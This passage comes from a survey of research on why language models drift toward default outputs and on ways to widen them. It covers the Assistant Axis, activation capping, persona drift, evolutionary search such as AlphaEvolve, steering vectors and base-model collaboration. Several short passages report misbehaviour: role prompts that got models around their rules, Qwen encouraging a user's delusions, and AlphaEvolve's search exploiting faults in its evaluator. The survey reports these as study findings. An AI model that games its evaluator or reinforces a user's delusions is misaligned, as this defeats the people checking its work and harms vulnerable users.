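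2. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded answers that didn't express the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself.
4. They subtracted the average role vector from the assistant's vector. The result is a direction in the model's activations, which they call the Assistant Axis.

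A reply's position along this axis shows how assistant-like the model's internal state is. In a separate analysis, the direction in which the role vectors differed most, calculated without the assistant's vector, was close to the same axis. Consultants and reviewers were at one end and bards and ghosts at the other, with the default assistant very near the consultants' end.

Pushing the activations along the axis also changed what the models wrote. When asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. With a push away from the assistant end, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo.

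Part of the axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models toward the assistant end, the models wrote more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training may therefore have built the assistant partly out of characters that the base model could already write.

### Which conversations move the assistant?

Lu and colleagues then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains, with another language model playing the user. The assistant drifted only slightly during coding and writing tasks, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three assistant models followed this pattern, regardless of which of three models played the user.

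The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The result suggests that a model can return quickly from drift when the subject changes, although the latest message isn't independent of the earlier ones, since a therapy conversation tends to produce more therapy messages.

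In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play an information broker who helps with insider trading, which moved it far from the assistant end. The user then asked several practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen gradually returned to its normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

The same effect could weaken a creative prompt. Models moved away from the assistant end when asked for a particular authorial voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one, but stayed near it when asked to edit and refine a text. A writer who gets a strange first draft and then asks for a series of small corrections may be steering the model back toward its default.

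### Holding the assistant in place

Developers have good reasons to prevent drift. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions about AI consciousness even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried. Their remedy, activation capping, changes an activation $h$ only when it falls too far from the assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\, 0)$$

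Here $v$ is the axis, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 5. An activation at 7 stays where it is, because the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0. For an activation at 2, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds three units of $v$ and moves it to 5.

Lu and colleagues applied the limit to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The models then gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to prompts that used a role to get around their rules, and did about as well as before on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

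None of those tests covered creative writing or variety, where the limit is likely to do the most damage. The limit was close to the assistant's typical position, so it would push most theatrical replies toward the ordinary assistant. It doesn't prevent all role-play. With the limit in place, Qwen still accepted the information broker's role but refused the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives.

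### Drift in long coding sessions

Lu and colleagues' coding conversations were short and simulated. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents, and compared 23 models using one session with 1,242 user turns.

At 12 points in the session, the researchers copied the text so far, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded it, so the questions couldn't affect the session itself. They compared the answers with those the model gave after meaningless filler of the same length. For example, a model might say it had no favourite programming language after the filler, but choose Python after the coding session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like).

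For 17 of the 23 models, the score after the real session was at least 0.30 points lower than after the filler. The drop was 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and close to zero for Opus 4.1. In a later test of newer models, Opus 5's score dropped by 1.20, while GPT-6's hardly changed.

The drift typically appeared early in a session and didn't keep growing. Compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space, didn't remove it. Across 169 compactions, the average change was only 0.03 points.

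Some of the models may have been picking up Claude's style, because all 23 were reading a session that Claude had generated. The size of the effect depends on the judge. Across all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of 0.165 points, but five judges from different model families disagreed about whether there was a drop at all. They agreed more on which models drifted most.

A single reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly every model close to the maximum score. But the reminder told the model that it had no aesthetic preferences, which almost answers a question about its favourite programming language. It also raised the scores of models that had barely drifted. An exchange with the same structure but no mention of a persona worked just as well as the reminder for keeping models to output formats. Ding and colleagues conclude that the reminder is a general reset and doesn't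 specifically correct drift.

### What happens when models talk to each other?

When two models talk only to each other, there is no person asking the practical questions that might return them to their default behaviour. The models can also mix up their roles. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) describes "echoing", in which one model gradually adopts the other's language and opinions.

Part of the cause is how the program labels the conversation. Their fix stores each message with its speaker's name, then relabels the whole history before each turn so that the next model's own messages appear as "self" and the other's as "partner". This reduced drift in all three models they tested, and human reviewers found no remaining echoing. The fix didn't change the words of the conversation, so some drift may come from labelling, which a prompt architecture can correct.

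Conversations with correct labels can still settle into recurring patterns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation tended to end in a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, while Grok 4.1 rarely agreed with its partner. Styles also differed by model in neutral discussions without assigned sides.

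One of Ko and Geiping's measures is weaker evidence than it appears. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But this ratio cannot fall below 1, and it equals 2 when both models give the same set of replies. Four of the eight models score below 2 and another scores 2.05. The differences in style and the similar results from repeated runs are better evidence.

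When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer to each other than when each debated a copy of itself. The models often influenced each other unequally. On a scale of influence, 0 means a model ends where it would have ended with its own copy, and 1 means it ends where its partner would have ended with its own copy. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27.

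The best-known recurring pattern is the "spiritual bliss" state described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of the model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of tests where the model had a specific task or role, according to a passage of the card quoted in a comment on the blog Astral Codex Ten. But when the models could end the conversation, they typically did so after about seven turns, before reaching that stage, according to an extract in Nautilus.

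Later models differ in the topics they settle on. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. The most common topic was consciousness for Sonnet 4 (about 72%) and Opus 4 (about 35%), and the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), which matches Haiku's behaviour in the debates. A few opening instructions evidently don't keep two models on varied subjects for long.

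### How often must a prompt repeat its demand?

A model's default manner varies with context. The same model can typically write one way in a new chat, another after hours of coding and a third when talking to a copy of itself. An unusual request competes with whatever the rest of the conversation makes likely, which changes with each message.

Keeping the description in the system prompt seems to be enough to maintain a name or an identity, provided the software sends it with every call. A manner of speaking also needs reminders during the conversation. In the student study, the score fell by about five points over a typical four-turn interval without a reminder and barely changed over an interval with one. The five-point figure includes the steep early drop, so it exaggerates the difference.

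Sending five reminders instead of three helped only slightly. With the full description, the average loss per interval fell from 2.19 to 2.12 points. But the program deleted each reminder after one reply, so five reminders covered only five of the student's 14 replies. Leins and colleagues didn't test a reminder before every reply, or one that stayed in the conversation.

Because the latest message strongly influences a model's position, the safest approach is probably to restate the demand in every request and say which part of it has faded. A program can do this automatically, though it uses some extra tokens. But these studies measured roles and styles, so they don't show whether repetition would also keep a model producing rare ideas.

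Starting a new conversation for each output keeps context from accumulating, but it brings back the problem from the study of character names, where models repeated the name Elara without access to their earlier outputs.

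## What does a multi-step system built around a model add?

A multi-step system leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the program that calls the model can keep a list of the names already used, even when each story comes from a separate conversation. It can also repeat a request hundreds of times, keep only the best replies and put them into the next prompt. And it can supply things the model is unlikely to produce, such as a new research paper or a truly random number.

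### How long is the wait for an outlier?

If a reply has a probability of $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ separate draws is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, a program needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

In the earlier example, sharpening reduced the probability of the boat name Tuesday from 5% to 0.08%. This raises the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing the name at least once from 59 to about 3,700.

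Drawing 3,700 replies is useful only if something can pick Tuesday out of them. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a scorer (a person, a program or another model) rates $n$ replies and keeps the best one. It can't keep a reply that the model didn't draw, so selection multiplies a reply's probability by at most $n$. With 59 draws, even a scorer that always rates Tuesday highest can raise Tuesday's probability from 0.08% to at most 4.7%.

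*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves a limit on how far selection can move the whole distribution, measured by its KL divergence from the original:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from the ranks of the replies. Give each reply a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's replies that score below it. The rank of a single draw is equally likely to be any number in that range. The best of $n$ draws ranks below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has a probability of $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. If no replies tie, the divergence is

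$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

and ties can only lower it.

With 59 draws the limit is 3.09, so selection raises the probability of the replies it keeps by a factor of at most $e^{3.09}$, or about 22, on a geometric average. The limit grows with the logarithm of $n$, so 3,700 draws raise it only to 7.22.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same limit to compare best-of-$n$ sampling with reinforcement learning. Training can move a distribution much further than best-of-$n$ sampling can. In the earlier example of a weak KL penalty, a small advantage in reward multiplied a reply's relative probability by more than $10^{43}$. If training has reduced a reply's relative probability by a similar factor, no practical number of draws will produce it.

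### Why does it help to feed results back?

The limit applies to samples from a single prompt. When a program puts the best result so far into the next prompt, the model samples from a different distribution, so the search can go further than it could with the first prompt alone.

Suppose a better algorithm requires three changes, each with an independent 1% chance of appearing in a draw from the model. All three appear together in about one draw in a million, so a 95% chance of success takes about three million draws. If a program scores each draw and builds on any change that raises the score, each stage needs about 406 draws, and the same chance of success takes about 1,200 in total. This works only if each change raises the score when it is added. If the first two changes do nothing without the third, the score gives the program no basis for keeping them.

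Researchers call this kind of search evolutionary because it alternates variation with selection. FunSearch, an early system from Google DeepMind, used small language models to evolve single functions of up to 20 lines, and needed millions of samples. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, a puzzle about sets of points with no three in a line. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, which evolves programs of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. Unlike FunSearch, the newer system benefits from stronger models.

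AlphaEvolve works in a loop:

1. A user supplies a simple working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any version of the program and returns a score.
2. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The prompt can also contain research papers and randomly chosen variations in wording.
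3. A language model proposes changes to the parent. The 2025 version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program with its score and returns to step 2.

The database combines a method that keeps the best program of each of several kinds with one that evolves separate populations. Both preserve programs that score slightly below the top scorers but work differently, since these may lead to a better result later.

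### What comes from the model and what from the evaluator?

The model suggests changes that are likely to make sense, whereas random edits to a program usually break it. The evaluator determines which changes are kept, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but doesn't affect the result.

Ordinary computation also contributes much to these systems' results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. When they wanted a good mathematical object and didn't need a general formula, they had the model write a search program instead of the object itself. Each program could try millions of candidates within a fixed time, such as 100 seconds. The search may therefore find an object that the model had almost no chance of writing directly.

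The best-known result is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications of complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. Some other methods already used fewer than 49, but they don't work recursively on larger matrices. The search found the new method through 15 successive changes to a standard program.

Showing that an output is new relative to the training data is usually hard, but a mathematical record is an exception, because a construction that beats every published one can't have been copied from any of them. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve beat the best known construction on about 20% of more than 50 problems and matched it on about 75%. Some gains are tiny, such as a bound that fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

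Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the system is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but undiscovered because nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They don't recommend it for problems that need a deep new insight. This fits the evidence from small transformers, where a prompt could combine familiar skills but not teach a new one.

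The people who set up the search also contribute a great deal:

- **Hints.** One problem asks for the smallest possible set of points on a $q$-by-$q$ grid that meets a condition about lines. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out about $q\log q$ points. When the prompt stated that a set leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ points was possible, without explaining how to build it, the system found one. For $q = 10{,}201$, and ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of omitted points from about 94,000 to 1,030,000.
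- **Scores.** In a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the obvious score is the number that touch. A score based on the distances between them worked better and faster, presumably because it rewards near misses.
- **Loopholes.** The search sometimes exploited faults in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, an evaluator that checks a condition only at certain points may accept an object that breaks it in between.

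Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. Those months seem to include repeated revisions after the first results came in.

Adding a cheaper, weaker model to the system can also help. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the cheap models' ideas are worse on average but add variety. On the harder grid problem, though, the cheap model alone couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

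Later systems keep the evaluator but change other parts of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source version that offers a good balance of quality and cost with open-weight models. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) adapts another open-source version to search for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without a forbidden pattern. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), a coding agent runs the search itself instead of proposing changes inside a fixed loop. The system periodically clears the agent's context, which saves money and, according to the paper, helps the agent find new ideas. The previous section showed that long coding sessions can shift a model's style, and a long record of old attempts might similarly keep it repeating old approaches.

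### Does a higher score mean a more unusual output?

The software around a model, which researchers call a harness, can greatly change the model's test results. It controls what text the model receives at each step and what carries over to the next.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's September 2026 scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations by compaction.

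| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort levels, but the second harness scored higher and was cheaper at every level.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why a harness can affect scores so much. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra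 support the same conclusion.

These gains came from a better harness that stopped erasing useful work, and they don't show that the model's outputs became more unusual. The games have fixed rules and goals, and the score rewards players who need few actions, so a model could get a perfect score by playing every game in the same efficient way.

### Can a system find the right answer when most attempts are wrong?

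On some tests, a higher score does require finding rare answers. ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid within two guesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that scored 72.9%, compared with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model on the leaderboard at the time. The system cost about two and a half times as much per task as GPT-5.2 Pro.

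The system generates up to 29 candidate answers with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the grids, some from a picture, and some from programs the models write. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read every candidate's reasoning together and choose two answers each, and a points system combines their choices.

Changing the form of the problem made some rare answers common. On one task, seven of ten picture-based attempts were right, compared with one of eight text-based attempts and none of the 11 programs. Of the 130 test grids for which the system produced all 29 candidates, 15 had correct answers from only one of the three forms.

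The judges can also select a correct answer that nearly every candidate missed. On one grid, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one gave the correct answer, which the judges included among their guesses. Across all 167 public test grids, judging solved seven more than a majority vote would have, and the most common answer was wrong on all seven.

But the judges failed to pick a correct answer for 17 other grids, even though at least one candidate was right. In one, the examples showed water flowing downward, and the test added walls that blocked it. Most candidates ignored the walls. A judge chose their answer, saying it had "discarded outliers", which included the candidates that had handled the walls correctly.

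Land also found that detailed instructions made the system worse on the hardest tasks. Telling the models to identify objects, then describe the change, then apply it led them toward the same wrong answers. Generating a hint first and solving the task in a second call also narrowed the range of candidates. The final prompt gives the examples and asks for an explanation and an answer.

These findings about prompts come from informal tests during development. Land never compared separate attempts with repeated revision at the same cost, and each main score comes from a single run. Land acknowledges that newer models have narrowed the gap between single models and systems like this one.

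### What if no program can check the answer?

AlphaEvolve can keep a strange program because its evaluator measures whether the program works. No such test exists for a story, so a system has to rely on judgments from people, who are slow, or from a model. AlphaEvolve lets users add a model's ratings for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity, but Novikov and colleagues focus on problems that a machine can grade.

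A biased judge can make selection worse than a single draw. Suppose a base model produces two boat names equally often, and the judge always prefers the more familiar one, Kittiwake. Given ten draws, the judge will choose Kittiwake 99.9% of the time. Repeated sampling therefore strengthens the judge's preference, and the evidence on reward models and typical text suggests that judges will often prefer the default output.

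Feeding a model's output back to it without a reliable evaluator can have a similar effect. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) had GPT-4o generate 100 product ideas and then revise each one twice to make it bolder. Many of the ideas converged on the same features, especially scents, apparently because the model defaulted to them when asked for a bolder product.

### Do groups of agents produce more varied ideas?

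Another approach is to give several copies of a model different roles and have them discuss a problem. The roles change each copy's prompt, but the copies share weights and therefore many defaults.

Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with more than 10,000 research proposals, mostly from DeepSeek-V3, on 20 topics. They ran 50 separate discussions per topic for each type of group and measured variety with the Vendi score, the effective number of different proposals in a set. When human experts compared pairs of sets, they judged the higher-scoring set more varied 87% of the time.

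A group of early-career researchers with no leader scored 8.08 for variety of ideas, while a group of experts from different fields scored 4.65. The experts' proposals received somewhat higher quality ratings, 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88, but the judge was DeepSeek-V3 itself. Expertise alone doesn't explain the difference in variety, because when all the agents talked as equals, senior roles produced more variety than junior ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

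Adding agents increased diversity very little. The Vendi score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven, so the score itself rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. The ratio fell because the number of agents grew, and it would have fallen to 0.44 if the score had stayed the same.

Groups started with more varied ideas when each agent wrote alone before reading the others' proposals. Splitting the agents into subgroups preserved more disagreement later. Chen and colleagues also mixed models from different companies (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), and the group types still ranked in the same order.

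These comparisons are mainly between types of group, so they don't show whether a discussion is better than asking one model many times. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) tests this more directly by measuring the share of ideas that don't duplicate another idea.

| Method | Share of ideas that aren't duplicates |
|---|---|
| One agent, no critique | 0.69 |
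| One agent that criticises and revises its ideas | 0.77 |
| Personas for the agent that proposes and revises | 0.81 |

Most of the gain comes from criticism and revision, and personas add a little more. Repeating the cycle helped for up to three rounds, unlike repeatedly asking for bolder product ideas. This may be because a critic can point out a specific weakness in each idea, while "bolder" is the same instruction every time. The extra rounds also require more model calls, so part of the gain may come from more computation.

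Keeping the agents apart isn't enough to produce variety. In the study of product ideas, generating each idea in a separate session sharply reduced it. Writing alone first did help Chen and colleagues' agents, but they had different roles and later read one another's work, whereas the product sessions presumably all started from the same prompt. A system probably needs both different starting points and a shared record of what it has already produced. For product ideas, the program that keeps this record also has to identify duplicates, which embeddings do only roughly.

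## What reduces the pull when activations or weights can be changed?

Besides changing the prompt, anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can alter its activations while it generates text, use its base version to generate some of the words, or change its weights.

### Activation steering

The usual recipe for activation steering has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ in one trait, such as flattering replies and frank ones.
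2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector.
4. As the model writes, add the vector to that layer's activations at every token, multiplied by a chosen strength $\alpha$.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, which averaged (2, 5) for flattering replies and (1, 1) for frank ones. The difference, (1, 4), is the steering vector. With $\alpha = 0.5$, activations of (3, 2) become (3.5, 4), and a negative $\alpha$ would push toward frankness. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) adds its vector halfway through the network so the remaining layers can act on the change. The Assistant Axis described earlier is a direction of the same kind.

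Whether steering works better than prompting depends on the target. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that, on Llama 3.1 8B, steering toward personality traits scored 90.8 on average and prompting scored 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. A trait may correspond to a single direction in the activations, but imitating a person requires many facts about them, which the model can recall when the prompt names that person.

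*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked on average but shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on some inputs. Steering worked better when the pairs of contrasting texts used to compute the vector differed in similar directions.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, investigated why simple steering vectors often work less well than prompts. They fed a model the same reply with and without the prompt that had produced it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a standard steering vector changes them equally at every token.

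They therefore built a version that calculates each token's strength from the activations at that token, and trained it to copy the effect of successful prompts. The table compares it with a simple vector and a prompt. The concept scores run from 0 to 2 and combine use of the concept with fluency and relevance. The trait scores compare replies that are equally coherent.

| Target and model | Simple vector | New method, all layers | Prompt |
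|---|---|---|---|
| 500 concepts, Gemma 2 2B | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 500 concepts, Gemma 2 9B | 0.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Traits, Llama 3.2 3B | 28.9 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Traits, Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.8 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

The new method beats the prompt in every row, but mostly by a small margin, and the gain on Gemma 2 2B came with less relevant answers. All four models tested followed fewer of IFEval's format instructions with the same version than with a prompt. Gemma 2 9B, for example, followed 71% with the method and 86% with the prompt.

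Combining steering with a prompt worked best. A single-layer version of the method, used with a prompt, raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on the format instructions from 62% to 86%, although a judge's coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy rose to 93% with almost no loss of coherence. This fits the earlier finding that steering and examples in a prompt each add to the log-odds of a behaviour.

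### Can steering make outputs more varied?

A fixed vector pushes every reply in the same direction, so it can replace one default with another. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) raises this problem and calculates a different vector for each of several answers the model writes at the same time. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) also uses steering to make outputs differ from one another.

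A vector can also target original thinking in general. Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CreativityNeuro* with the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words as different in meaning as possible. They built a steering vector from the difference between a model's high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Across six models of 3 to 14 billion weights, steering reached on average the 93.9th percentile of human scores, while prompting reached the 87.9th. A vector built from creative and uncreative prompts instead of scored answers reached only the 87.8th.

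They also tried changing the weights directly, without training. Their method, CreativityNeuro, runs the model on creative prompts such as "Surprise me" and on others such as "Be precise". It rates each weight's importance by multiplying its size by the size of the activations it receives, then strengthens the weights that are important for the creative prompts but not for the others. The method reached the 94.1st percentile, about the same as steering.

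The two methods differed much more on other tasks. Schapiro and colleagues had 720 people rate the models' uses for everyday objects and ideas for game-show challenges. CreativityNeuro raised the originality of the uses by 0.36 standard deviations and their surprise by 0.43, while activation steering gave no reliable improvement. CreativityNeuro also made the uses less practical, and the paper reports that the method couldn't separate the weights that creative thinking depends on from those that factual thinking depends on.

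The researchers chose each model's settings by its results on the word task, so those results probably overstate how well CreativityNeuro works. The human ratings are better evidence because they cover tasks that weren't used to choose the settings.

### Letting the base model write some of the words

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 8B. The base model's answers were more varied, with 8.1 different answers in ten compared with the assistant's 2.6, but a reward model gave them a lower average score, 1.3 compared with 7.6.

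BACo runs the base model and the assistant on the same text and chooses which one supplies the next token. In its best version, it uses the assistant whenever the assistant's most likely token is punctuation or formatting. Otherwise, it uses the base model if the base model's most likely token has a probability below a threshold, and the assistant if not.

With a threshold of 0.3, the base model would write the next word after "My favourite tree is the", where its top choice might have a probability of 0.15. The assistant would write the next word after "Once upon a", where the base model might give "time" a probability of 0.98. Raising the threshold lets the base model write more of the words. It tends to write most near the start of a reply, where the sampling experiments showed that changing one or two tokens can alter everything that follows.

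Four expert annotators compared BACo with the assistant alone on prompts from NoveltyBench. They found BACo's answers more varied for 79% of the prompts and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for the assistant's. A reward model had scored the two almost equally, so the gap in quality is surprising. On prompts from real conversations, BACo's answers were more varied 64% of the time, and its lead in quality was smaller.

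Wang and colleagues report that BACo jointly improves diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest methods that leave the weights unchanged. The only prompting methods they tested were paraphrased prompts and repeated requests in one conversation, so the result doesn't show whether BACo beats verbalized sampling or asking for a plain list.

BACo's benefit depends on the base model. On a measure of how much of the range between variety and quality a method can cover, BACo scored 0.47 and a single assistant at various temperatures scored 0.20. When Wang and colleagues mixed two assistant models in the same way, the score was 0.01. Someone with only commercial assistants therefore can't get the same benefit by alternating between them.

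BACo sometimes ends a reply too early when set for high variety, though a program can detect short replies and restart them. BACo also requires running two models at once.

### Putting pretrained layers back

A base model and its assistant version have the same number of layers, so a developer can combine layers from both into one model. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* replaces a block of consecutive layers in the assistant with the corresponding layers from the base model. The combined model is no larger or slower than the original assistant.

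To choose the block, the researchers asked for random digits or letters within a stated range, such as a digit from 0 to 5. For every possible block, they calculated how much probability fell on valid answers and how evenly it was spread among them. They picked the block with the most even spread that kept at least 90% of the assistant's probability on valid answers. The search took an hour or less on one graphics processor. The chosen block had six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and 11 in Gemma 2 9B.

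The same blocks also made creative writing more varied. Averaged over jokes, poems and stories from Llama and Gemma, the distance in meaning between outputs rose by 39%, while a judge model's quality scores fell by 3%.

The paper's reported average gain of 42.5% includes doubtful results for Qwen 2.5 7B. The diversity figures for Qwen's poems and stories are identical, which looks like a copying error. The method also restored Qwen's last 16 layers, and one of the control conditions should have done the same, yet the paper reports that 98% of answers were correct with the method and 70% with the control.

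The restored models also beat verbalized sampling on questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US national park". The table shows the share of possible right answers that appeared at least once in 128 attempts and the share of attempts that were correct.

| | Llama: answers found | Llama: correct | Gemma: answers found | Gemma: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, ordinary prompt | 20.4% | 98.6% | 9.6% | 99.4% |
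| Assistant, verbalized sampling | 36.5% | 95.4% | 19.2% | 92.6% |
| Restored layers, ordinary prompt | 46.1% | 96.8% | 30.7% | 97.8% |
| Restored layers, verbalized sampling | 64.3% | 92.4% | 36.3% | 91.9% |

Using both methods together found the most answers, so the prompt alone hadn't recovered everything that post-training suppressed. But the model was asked for only four answers at a time. Asking for a longer list might have narrowed the gap, because long lists did well in the comparisons described earlier.

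Some of the recovered outputs were correct solutions the assistant rarely or never produced. For each assistant, the researchers took 100 mathematics questions it got wrong when it always chose the most probable token. Within 64 random attempts, the Llama assistant solved 66% of its questions and the restored version solved 95%. For Gemma, the figures were 26% and 84%. Choosing questions the assistant had failed puts it at some disadvantage, but 64 attempts give it many chances to find a correct solution.

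### Why a simple reward for variety isn't enough

Developers can also train the assistant itself to give more varied answers. Wang and colleagues cite 2025 papers (Lanchantin et al., Chung et al. and Li et al.) that add diversity as a goal in preference optimisation. Wang and colleagues describe such methods as effective, but warn that changing the model's distribution can weaken its safety and helpfulness.

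The simplest reward for variety would add $\eta$ times the entropy of the model's outputs to the training objective given earlier. If $\pi^*$ is the best model without this bonus and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the same steps as before give

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi^*(y)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}$$

This has the same effect as sampling whole replies at a temperature of $1 + \eta/\beta$. In the boat-name example, a bonus with $\eta = 2\beta$ is equivalent to a temperature of 3, which made nearly all the outputs nonsense. A useful reward therefore has to favour variety only among good replies, or training has to specify which outputs are valid and how likely each should be.

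### Training on known distributions

A mathematical distribution gives exact target probabilities for a model's outputs. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models of 0.6 to 27 billion weights on requests for one random number from a stated distribution. One method trains on many numbers drawn from the target distribution, and the other trains on the correct probability of every next token.

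Suppose each digit is a token and the answer should be 10 with probability 0.2, 12 with probability 0.3 and 25 with probability 0.5. The first digit should then be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ or 2 with probability 0.6. Training moves the model's probabilities toward these values.

The training prompts covered 24 families of distribution, and the test included 12 others. One of the new families had four separate peaks, although no training family had more than one peak inside its range. Both methods typically reduced the error on new families and settings to between a half and a quarter of its original size. When Baldelli and colleagues reworded the request in four ways, the fine-tuned models' worst result was still better than the original model's best.

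The benefit extended to requests without stated probabilities, such as naming a random city or food. The number of possible first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew 10 to 100 times larger. Most models also got higher utility scores on NoveltyBench, which reflect both quality and variety. Some models became worse at arithmetic.

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning to draw from the distributions it could already describe. An obvious reward would score a whole group of draws by how well it matched the target. But their training method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each draw's reward. If every draw has the same score, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing. They therefore gave draw $i$, with outcome $x_i$, its own reward:

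$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

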